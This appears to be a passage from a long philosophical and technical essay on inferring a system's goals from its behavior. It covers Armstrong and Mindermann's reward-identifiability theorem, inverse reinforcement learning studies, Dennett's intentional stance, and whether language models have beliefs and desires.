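- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The planner returns π whatever its input, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The mouse wants nothing and just does what it does.
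- **Greedy planner, reward for following the policy.** The reward function gives 1 for doing what π does in a state and 0 for anything else. The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, which is always the one π picks.
- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for following the policy.** The reward function gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The mouse dislikes everything it does and always picks what it dislikes.

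For the curtain mouse, the greedy pair is the same as "likes cheese except behind curtains", with different numbers. It sounds like an ordinary taste because the mouse makes only one decision. For a chess player, the same method gives one point for every move she actually makes, including blunders, and nothing for winning.

### How much can go wrong

A robot that fetches things for the mouse might look for a cautious policy, one that does tolerably well whatever the mouse wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that there is a limit to how well this can work. The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π under reward function R. For any policy π the robot might follow,

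max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In other words, for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R* be the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy, which earns M, and the worst, which earns m. If the robot's policy earns V under R*, its regret is M − V. Under −R*, the best policy earns −m and the robot's policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever V is, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more.

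The curtain mouse's regrets follow the same pattern. They are 2/3 if it likes cheese and 4/3 if it hates it, which adds up to 2, the most any policy can lose here. A robot that flips a coin each time has a regret of 1 either way. A robot that always does the same thing in each place can do worse, because a reward function could give −1 to everything it does and +1 to every alternative, which would make its regret 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, either of which might be the one that gives reward. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

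These are worst cases, and someone with an opinion about which rewards are likely could do better by averaging. But that opinion has to cover planners as well. The probability of seeing policy π given reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), a view about which planners are likely, this quantity is undefined, and Bayes' theorem can't get started. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's observation that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

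### Occam's razor

The standard answer in machine learning to theorems of this kind is to prefer simple hypotheses. The hypothesis "likes cheese, errs at curtains" looks simpler than a planner with a whole policy written into it. If the sensible ways to split behavior into a reward and a planner are generally the simplest, Occam's razor could supply the missing premise.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by its Kolmogorov complexity K_L(p, R), the length of the shortest program in some programming language L that outputs a description of the pair. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record.

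Every decomposition (p, R) already contains the policy π, because a program can recover π by running the planner p on the reward function R. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, they define a planner that returns π whatever the input and set the reward to zero. For the greedy pair, they define a reward of 1 for the action π picks and 0 for any other, and add a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. These extra lines have the same length whether π describes a mouse or a person.

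Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if none of four conversions adds more than *c* bits to the complexity of any pair. Three of the conversions take any pair to one of the three degenerate pairs, and the fourth takes any (p, R) to its sign-flipped version (−p, −R). Two pairs have comparable complexity if their complexities differ by at most *c* bits.

Proposition 7 states that in a *c*-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest decomposition of π. To prove it, take the simplest decomposition, whatever it is, and convert it. By definition, the conversion adds at most *c* bits, so

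K_L(degenerate pair) ≤ K_L(simplest pair) + c.

By Proposition 8, if (p, R) is a decomposition of π, then so is (−p, −R), and the two have comparable complexity. Both produce the same policy because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Flipping the signs adds at most *c* bits, and flipping them again restores the original pair, so their complexities differ by at most *c* bits. For any description of a person who likes cheese, there is another of about the same length in which the person hates cheese but plans as if they liked it.

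The mouse is too simple for the propositions to matter much. It has eight possible deterministic policies, so three bits are enough to pick one out, and any realistic *c* is larger than that. The propositions matter for something like a person, whose policy might take billions of bits to write down.

Even a small *c* can let Occam's razor favor one pair over another, however. The razor is usually applied as a prior that halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit. If the minus signs in Proposition 8 add ten bits, the pair without them starts out 1,024 times as likely as the pair with them. But which pair needs the minus signs depends on the language used to describe them. If the language's basic search operation finds the lowest score instead of the highest, the shorter pair for a rational cheese lover describes it as hating cheese and planning backwards. The ten-bit advantage therefore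 depends on the observer having chosen a language whose basic search operation finds the highest score.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument depends on the choice of language. A language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. The complexities assigned by any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Which languages count as reasonable is an open question, so they argue only that their conversions can be written briefly in common ones. For instance, finding the highest number in a list takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

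### Is the sensible pair more complicated?

The two propositions don't establish that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair over the sensible one, because both pairs could be close to the minimum complexity. Conjecture 9 is that the sensible pair is not close to it, and Armstrong and Mindermann support this with informal arguments. They have no formal definition of "sensible", which they note would probably solve the whole problem.

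Their first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible decomposition must imply how strong this anchoring bias is in each situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because the person never makes a mistake on the indifferent and greedy accounts and always makes one on the anti-greedy account.

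They also argue that a sensible decomposition depends on choices that the policy doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions also affects what people say about their own values. So a decomposition contains information about whoever made it, in addition to the information in the policy.

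Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as an indication, not a proof.

I find these arguments weaker than the propositions. They mostly show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the policy.

A person's behavior comes from a brain, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing what the person wants and how the person pursues it. The sensible pair of reward function and planner, however long, would then also be close to the minimum length. Similarly, in physics we could replace the laws of nature with a single law stating that everything happens exactly as it does, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws. The analogy is limited, because a degenerate account that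 predicts every event is good enough for prediction, but learning what a person wants requires an account with the right reward function.

Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, the pair with the opposite reward would be at most *c* bits more complex.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair is slow. Its planner finds the action with the highest reward by checking every action, and each check runs the whole policy. In a game with 30 legal moves, that makes it about 30 times slower than following the policy. So perhaps a measure that penalizes slow programs would rule the pair out.

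Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the running time to the length of the programs, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time, so a thirtyfold slowdown adds about five bits. Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, which runs the policy once and never evaluates its reward function. For the greedy pair, they suppose that the planner receives the source code of the reward function. The planner can then check whether the code has the form "1 if the action is the one π picks, otherwise 0", and if so, run π once and return the answer, which takes hardly longer than running the policy. They only sketch the proof, and this part of it requires planners that can read source code.

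Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that uses the indifferent construction in some states and the greedy construction in the rest, because this spreads the complexity over both the planner and the reward function.

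### Normative assumptions

People regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which might concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior.

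A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, suggested that a few obvious assumptions would rule out a lot. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems enough to dismiss the idea that they plan backwards. Armstrong replied that excluding any specific wrong reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that there are so many of them that excluding them all more or less means writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter thought it might be enough to reduce the share of harmful ones.

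Making a sandwich is evidence of what someone wants only if the observer already assumes that people mostly do what serves their goals. Someone who wanted to be stabbed, but chose actions that defeated their own goals, would also have made a sandwich. The observer's assumption is normative, though hardly controversial.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate another approach, which is to look at how a person decides. Alice is playing Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and estimate her chance of winning from the cards, calling if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and estimate that chance from his behavior, calling if it is below one half.

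Reading the program seems to settle what Alice wants only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, so somebody has to work out what their parts represent. The two programs would also behave differently if Bob started to look nervous, since the second Alice would fold and the first would still call. One could therefore tell from a complete policy which program Alice is running, but by Theorem 1 that policy would still fit both a love of money and a love of Bob.

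Armstrong later proposed a procedure that builds in the assumptions. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it starts from "partial preferences", which are simple judgments that one thing is better than another within the person's mental model at the time. It then sorts these judgments into levels and combines them from the top down into a single utility function.

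### Learning the mistakes from data

Another option is to make only a weak assumption about the planner and learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this with simulated agents. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A model built on the wrong assumption about the student's bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

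"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" first assumes that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough to identify the reward, because an agent that always minimizes the opposite reward is just as consistent. The paper therefore also assumes either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows what it wants in some of the tasks.

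The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network learned a planner and the reward functions together from 8,000 policies. To build in the assumption that agents are near-optimal, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. They then planned optimally for each inferred reward function and measured how much of the true reward this earned. On average, it earned 86.4% of the maximum, compared with 2.6% without the initial training.

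The network without that training was still better at predicting the agents' actions. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from an optimal planner. It also did better on the short-sighted and overconfident agents and on two kinds of agent prone to temptation. So the better predictor of behavior was nearly useless for inferring what the agents wanted, as one would expect from the theorem.

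The learned planners were not a clear success either. On average they recovered more of the reward than a network that assumed optimal agents (67.0%) or agents with random noise (79.7%). But when the agent was optimal, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 86% to 87% for the two main learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating the planner with a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

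Most current methods fix the planner in advance. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), economists and machine learning researchers who infer preferences from behavior both assume that people maximize expected reward. This can work well. Researchers inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, makes the weaker assumption that a demonstration comes from a planner with limited rationality, and works backwards from it to the intent.

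Rawat and Rust also describe how economics and machine learning use the same formula but attach different goals to it. In both fields, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/σ), where σ is a noise parameter. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, σ ≈ 1.44 produces the mouse that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time. The economist's mouse always does what it most wants, but its tastes vary from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. The machine learning researcher's mouse has steady tastes and also values randomness for its own sake. The two mice have the same policy, and neither makes mistakes.

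Once someone fixes such a planner, the policy reveals far more about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem for exponential planners like this one. If the observer knows how the world works and how much the system discounts the future, the policy determines the reward function up to an adjustment that depends only on the state. For the 80% mouse with σ fixed at 1.44, stepping toward the cheese must be worth 2 more than stepping away. The observer can still add the same number to the value of both steps without changing what the mouse prefers.

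This precision depends on assuming the right planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the three most common planning assumptions: perfect optimality and two kinds of noisy optimality. Under all three, reward inference can be highly sensitive to a wrong discount rate, a wrong model of the environment or small changes in the observed policy. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that a very mild error in the planning assumption can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They don't expect anyone to find a model of human behavior that is entirely free of such errors.

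### A fixed standard still gives twins the same verdict

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a claim about a system's goals needs a standard of rationality as well as a policy. This doesn't imply that the claim depends on what goes on inside the system.

Choose one planner p₀ and use it for every system. Then define "S wants R" to mean

p₀(R) = π_S,

where π_S is the policy of S. This is an extensional predicate, since nothing about S enters it except the policy. The same is true of a standard that involves probabilities. If an observer fixes a prior over planners and reward functions, the posterior probability of each reward function depends only on the policy.

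Different standards of rationality attribute different preferences to the same mouse. If mice always choose what is best for them, then the curtain mouse dislikes cheese behind curtains, and a mouse that takes cheese everywhere likes it everywhere. If mice choose well in the open and badly at curtains, then the curtain mouse likes cheese everywhere, and the mouse that takes cheese everywhere dislikes it behind curtains and takes it there by mistake. The mice's policies don't settle which standard is right, so someone has to defend one over the other. But they can apply either standard without examining the inside of any mouse.

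Examining the mouse's internals wouldn't remove the need for a standard either. Armstrong describes a machine whose complete program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The program doesn't show whether the machine wants to press the first button and the switch forces it to stop, whether it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or whether the switch changes what it wants.

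We need to know an agent's internal mechanism to attribute a reward function only if our standard of rationality depends on that mechanism. Two curtain mice could have the same policy even though one can't make out the cheese through the fabric and the other sees it and turns away. An observer who says that the first mouse made a mistake and the second expressed a preference is using facts about their eyes and brains. No extensional predicate can match both verdicts, because it depends only on the policy. Theorem 1 doesn't require this distinction. A rule that counts both cases as mistakes, or both as preferences, also settles which reward function to attribute.

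## Treating a goal as the best explanation of behavior

Once we fix a standard of rationality, we can judge every policy by it, but someone has to choose the standard. In Dennett's intentional stance, the standard is that a system acts rationally on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances. The system's goals are then the ones in the interpretation that best predicts its behavior.

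### Predicting a chess computer and a mouse

Dennett (1971) introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could predict its moves by tracing the physical effects of each input through its circuits (the physical stance), or by reading the program and assuming that every part does its job (the design stance). Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for either method to be practical. It was easier to take the intentional stance, which meant working out the best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett did not claim at this point that the computer really had beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them gave useful predictions.

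He also gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Nearly everyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its training. We suppose that it knows where the cat and the cheese are, wants to eat and avoid danger, and will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

The prediction depends on the assumption of rationality. An observer who knew everything the mouse believed and wanted, but did not assume it would act sensibly, could not predict anything it would do, including whether it would walk up to the cat. Dennett also accepted the circle between beliefs and desires that Chisholm had complained about. He thought three things anchor it: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

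*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) gives rules for applying the intentional stance. Under these rules, we credit a system with believing the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. We also credit it with basic desires, such as those for food and survival, and with desires for whatever it thinks will serve them. We start by assuming that it is perfectly rational and revise downward as necessary. False beliefs and self-destructive desires are possible, but each needs a special explanation.

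These rules narrow the explanations for the curtain mouse, which takes cheese in the open but not behind a curtain. They exclude the explanation that it hates cheese and plans backwards, because that makes both its desires and its reasoning bizarre. But they conflict over the other two. The assumption of rationality favors the explanation that the mouse dislikes cheese behind curtains, while the rule about basic desires favors the explanation that it always wants food and makes a mistake at curtains.

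### Lecterns, Martians and real patterns

If successful prediction were enough for something to have goals, almost anything would have them. Dennett points out that we could say the lectern he is speaking from believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. The same objection applies to McGregor and colleagues' testing environments, which make any deterministic policy look perfectly rational.

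But observers differ in how much they already know. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they would foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

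*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defines patterns more exactly. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete item-by-item record, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett's example is a grid of 900 dots that form five black bars, with random errors. Recording every dot takes 900 bits. Ten bits can identify any one dot, so if nine dots are wrong, the description needs only a short rule for the bars and about 90 bits of exceptions. If half the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 4,500 bits, more than the full record, and the bars are no longer visible.

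The mouse that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time also shows a real pattern. If we know where the cheese was, recording the mouse's steps over 1,000 trials takes 1,000 bits without the pattern and about 722 with an efficient code that uses it. However, "steps away from the cheese, with 80% errors" allows the same saving. We can't determine from compression alone whether the mouse wants cheese and sometimes makes mistakes, or hates cheese and usually makes mistakes. We need the assumption of rationality to prefer the first description.

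Dennett does not require an inner sentence to match each belief or desire. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if sentence-like structures in the brain produce the pattern we see in behavior. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of this hypothesis to prove correct, but he treated it as a separate empirical claim. In *Real Patterns* he produces nearly the same bars by a different process. He scatters black dots more densely around five centers, then repeatedly picks a small group of dots at random and gives them all the majority's color. This creates sharp edges, although the program has no rule for drawing them. A close look can reveal which process was used, but Dennett thinks it can still be reasonable to describe both results simply as bars.

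### Davidson and Lewis on interpretation

Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) concerns an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, but only if she is usually right about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly consistent and right.

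Charity rules out some of the explanations in which a strange belief compensates for a strange desire. An interpreter who follows it would prefer the reading of the lever mouse's answers in which the mouse is right about how often the lever works. Charity doesn't help us choose among the three accounts of the curtain mouse, because the mouse has the same true beliefs in all of them. Davidson thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs, so he would not have applied the method to mice.

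In a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis asks how all the physical facts about a man named Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Under his version of charity, we credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that someone with Karl's life history ought to have, including reasonable mistakes. Another principle requires those beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does.

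In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that it is not enough for the beliefs and desires we attribute to someone to give good reasons for their behavior. If Karl would see and do the same things in two possible situations, we can swap both the probabilities and the values we say he assigns to them. The same actions remain rational, but we may now be attributing absurd expectations and desires to him. Lewis therefore prefers contents that involve natural properties, which makes a desire for cheese a better candidate than a desire for something that is cheese until Tuesday and chalk afterward.

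Lewis starts from the physical facts about Karl, which include the state of his brain as well as his behavior. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) classes Lewis as a "deep" theorist, who takes beliefs and desires to be internal states that cause behavior. He classes Davidson and Dennett as "shallow" theorists, who treat beliefs and desires as dispositions of the whole system.

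### Whether the best interpretation depends only on behavior

We can write a shallow theory as a formal condition. Let π_S be the policy of system S, and let an interpretation I be a package of beliefs and desires. A set of norms N gives each interpretation a score N(I, π_S) for how well it predicts and makes sense of the policy. Then:

S wants X if and only if every interpretation with the highest score N(I, π_S) includes a desire for X.

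MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, formalizes the predictive part of such a score. As with a fixed planner, the goal claim is extensional relative to N, so the copying mouse wants cheese if and only if the planning mouse does.

Dennett's own norms depend partly on what a creature needs, not only on its policy, and a living mouse and a battery-powered replica could behave alike but need different things. The thermostat raises a similar problem. We might say it wants the room to be warmer, but the same mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It would still respond to electrical signals in the same way, but we would describe its goal differently. We could define its inputs as temperatures instead of signals, but then two thermostats would have to share the right connections to the world to count as behavioral twins.

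Dennett adds that this kind of substitution gets harder as a system becomes more complex. Suppose a thermostat could also see people shivering, be told how cold they were, and shop for the cheapest fuel. If someone connected it to a water tank, it would detect the difference and respond. So the richer a system's input-output function, the more we can infer from it about what the system's goals concern.

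How the system works may also matter, because whether an explanation of its behavior is good enough may depend on the competing explanations. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald defend a conditional claim about interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behavior well. They judge explanations by their accuracy, the range of circumstances they cover, and how easily we can derive predictions from them.

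Lederman and Mahowald give the example of ELIZA, an early chat program that gave scripted responses. They say that if ELIZA convinced someone for an hour that it had beliefs and desires, that person would be wrong, because describing ELIZA as a lookup table better predicts its mistakes.

We prefer the lookup-table description of ELIZA because it predicts ELIZA's outputs, not because of how ELIZA was built. It would predict the outputs of a behavioral twin just as well, even if the twin ran a completely different program. If we compare all descriptions that fit the outputs, we still reach the same conclusion about both programs.

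The two mice can get different verdicts if we compare the intentional explanation only with true descriptions of how each system works. For the copying mouse, "a signal from either eye triggers a step to that side" is short, true and perfectly predictive, so saying that the mouse wants cheese adds nothing. The same description predicts every step of the planning mouse, but that mouse doesn't work that way. Under this rule, the planning mouse might want cheese even though the copying mouse does not.

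Dennett's texts give some support to both rules. In 1971 he wrote that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and those strategies could draw on what that person knows about its design. By 1981 he rejected the idea that a system could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. In 1991 he required a pattern to give a more compact description than the item-by-item record, but not the most compact description possible. His later position is therefore closer to the extensional answer. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion: a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. If the program has to interpret internal states as well as outputs, this criterion could also distinguish behavioral twins.

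### Dennett's reply to the charge of behaviorism

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that his apparently shallow criterion places a "severe constraint" on what a believer must be like inside. This seems to conflict with a behaviorist reading. Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne challenged him on this, and in *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) concedes they are probably right that some of his statements about behaviorism contradict each other.

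He nevertheless leans toward logical behaviorism. He agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs. He calls this a "serious" necessity but declines to say whether it is a conceptual truth or a consequence of the laws of nature. He says that if he ever met a plausible believer without the right kind of structure, his theory would fail, and that would concern him far more than what to call the thing.

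He compares the question to whether a magnet is defined by attracting iron or by how its atoms line up. Physicists have little reason to choose between these definitions because the two properties go together. The comparison is less helpful for software, because an engineer can deliberately write two very different programs that compute the same function. People may well have to decide whether a goal claim applies to both.

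Dennett's example of Tweedledum and Tweedledee suggests he would say that the copying mouse and the planning mouse do not differ in what they want. One of the pair recognizes faces by checking a list of features, and the other by taking in the face as a whole. If they performed identically under all experimental conditions, Dennett would call the difference physiological, too fine-grained to count as psychological. He adds that it is no big deal where we draw this line, though it matters to someone who has to prove a claim about a goal.

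### When two interpretations are equally good

Sometimes no single interpretation is best. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who use different accounts of a woman named Ella's beliefs and desires to predict what she will do. Each account predicts correctly most of the time, and each man treats his failures as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. If the two accounts do equally well in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which one is correct.

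Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation could be right, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

Even complete agreement about behavior might not settle what a system wants. Dennett describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Similarly, the accounts of the curtain mouse all give the same moves but differ on which moves are mistakes.

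Dennett thinks that radically different interpretations are a negligible problem in practice for beings as complex as people. He cites John McCarthy's comparison with codes, in which a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. But Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped pairs exist for any policy, however complex. Observing more behavior doesn't eliminate them, so Dennett's confidence has to rest on his norms about what people want and how sensibly they pursue it.

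On this view, claims about a system's goals still depend only on its input-output behavior. Two systems with the same input-output behavior have the same set of best interpretations, so if a claim is true on some of these interpretations and false on others, it is equally unsettled for both systems.

### New names in language models

Lederman and Mahowald apply these ideas to the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. On this view, a model passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences. They reply that the words in these sentences can inherit their meanings from the training text, and that the sentences can be meaningful as wholes because training on intelligible text causes the model to produce intelligible text.

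New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody used it for him in the training text, so it can't have inherited that reference from there. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

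On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people could supply this intention:

- **People who rate the model's answers.** They influence its later training, but a model without that training could probably also produce new names.
- **The model's creators.** They may have built it for another purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
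- **The person writing the prompt.** There may be no such person, because a random process could produce the same prompt.
- **Readers.** This is the most promising option, but it has to explain why readers can't also give meaning to a sentence that the wind happens to write in sand.

If a model has intentions, we don't need a new theory of names to explain how the names it invents refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald present this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they acknowledge that one could instead deny that these names refer to anything. The argument is also indirect, since it depends on a theory of how names work.

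Their more direct argument is about prediction. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights explain these answers in principle, but nobody can easily derive the answers from the weights. If we assume the model believes that Lu is a French history professor, we can predict most of the answers at once. This supports ascribing beliefs to the model, but it gives little evidence about what the model wants.

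### What a chatbot might want

Frankish uses the intentional stance to argue that chatbots have many beliefs but only one basic desire. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married. It said Berdychiv, then gave consistent answers about where Balzac's bride was that day and where a fan should go to see the town where he married. We can predict all these answers by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

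In Frankish's view, a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", which consists of giving responses that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, just as a chess computer wants only to play chess. He sees no reason to add a desire to inform or help the user, because a chatbot has no needs that communication would serve. He considers it less useful to interpret a chatbot as wanting to predict the next word, because we would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about word sequences to it before we could predict what it would say.

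Frankish admits that we might also interpret people as playing the chat game if we looked only at their words. We ascribe more desires to people because of everything else they do. But some AI systems now do much more than chat. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses coding agents that divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. We naturally say that such an agent wants the program to work, and this desire predicts its actions much better than a single desire to play the chat game.

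Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the evidence as inconclusive. They note that users set the agents' goals, that the agents start each session without memory of earlier ones, and that training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. If the test is purely predictive, it shouldn't matter that a goal came from a user. A patchwork would matter more, because no single set of desires would then predict the behavior well.

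### The role-play objection

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the prompt can lead to very different behavior. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. It acted as if it had an object in mind but had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues also reject the idea that the underlying model is an actor with goals of its own.

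An interpretationist can agree about the object, since no particular choice of object would have helped us predict the final answer. They can still attribute other goals that do help with prediction, such as keeping the answers consistent.

One reply that Goldstein and Levinstein suggest is that each conversation involves a different agent. A chatbot may want to win at chess in one conversation and have no interest in chess in another. We can express this formally. Let π be the model's complete input-output function, c the prompt that sets up a character, and h whatever comes after it. The character's policy is

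π_c(h) = π(c followed by h).

"The character wants X" is a claim about π_c, while "the model wants X" is a claim about π. The first can be true when the second is false. Both claims reduce to input-output behavior if the norms of interpretation use only the function.

Their other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different characters. In that case, the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This explanation could become as empty as the one for the lectern if we could call any output an attempt to please. It has to predict something, such as what the model will do when pleasing the user conflicts with staying in character. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model's strategies in games stay the same when the prompts change.

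Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that poor or strange performance does not show that a system has no mind. Young children make things up and wander off mid-conversation, yet we don't doubt that they have thoughts and desires. This is a fair reply to someone who treats every mistake as decisive, but interpretationists still have to count mistakes, because mistakes make an interpretation less accurate. Lederman and Mahowald say that if a model were radically inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

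We can usually tell an actor from the character because the actor eventually stops playing the part. A chatbot may drop a character when the user asks it to. But suppose that after a certain prompt, no further input would make it drop the character. Its policy after that prompt could then be identical to that of a system built to pursue the character's goals from the start. If we interpreted the two systems from these policies alone, we would attribute the same goals to both. To say that the chatbot was only pretending, we would have to consider how it behaves under other prompts or how it produces its answers.

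## Fixing a standard of rationality and measuring the fit

Dennett gave no formula for how well an interpretation fits a system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues propose one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a policy and a candidate utility function (their term for a reward function), MEG measures how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues that utility than by guessing at random. "The mouse wants cheese" can then be restated as "the mouse's MEG for cheese is at least c", which someone can prove or disprove.

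### From a policy to a number

The calculation starts with a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and what directly affects what. For the mouse in the grid, the variables are the side the cheese is on (S), the mouse's step (D), and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). S affects D, and S and D together determine T. The observer then hypothesizes that D is a decision the mouse makes in pursuit of a utility that depends on T, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

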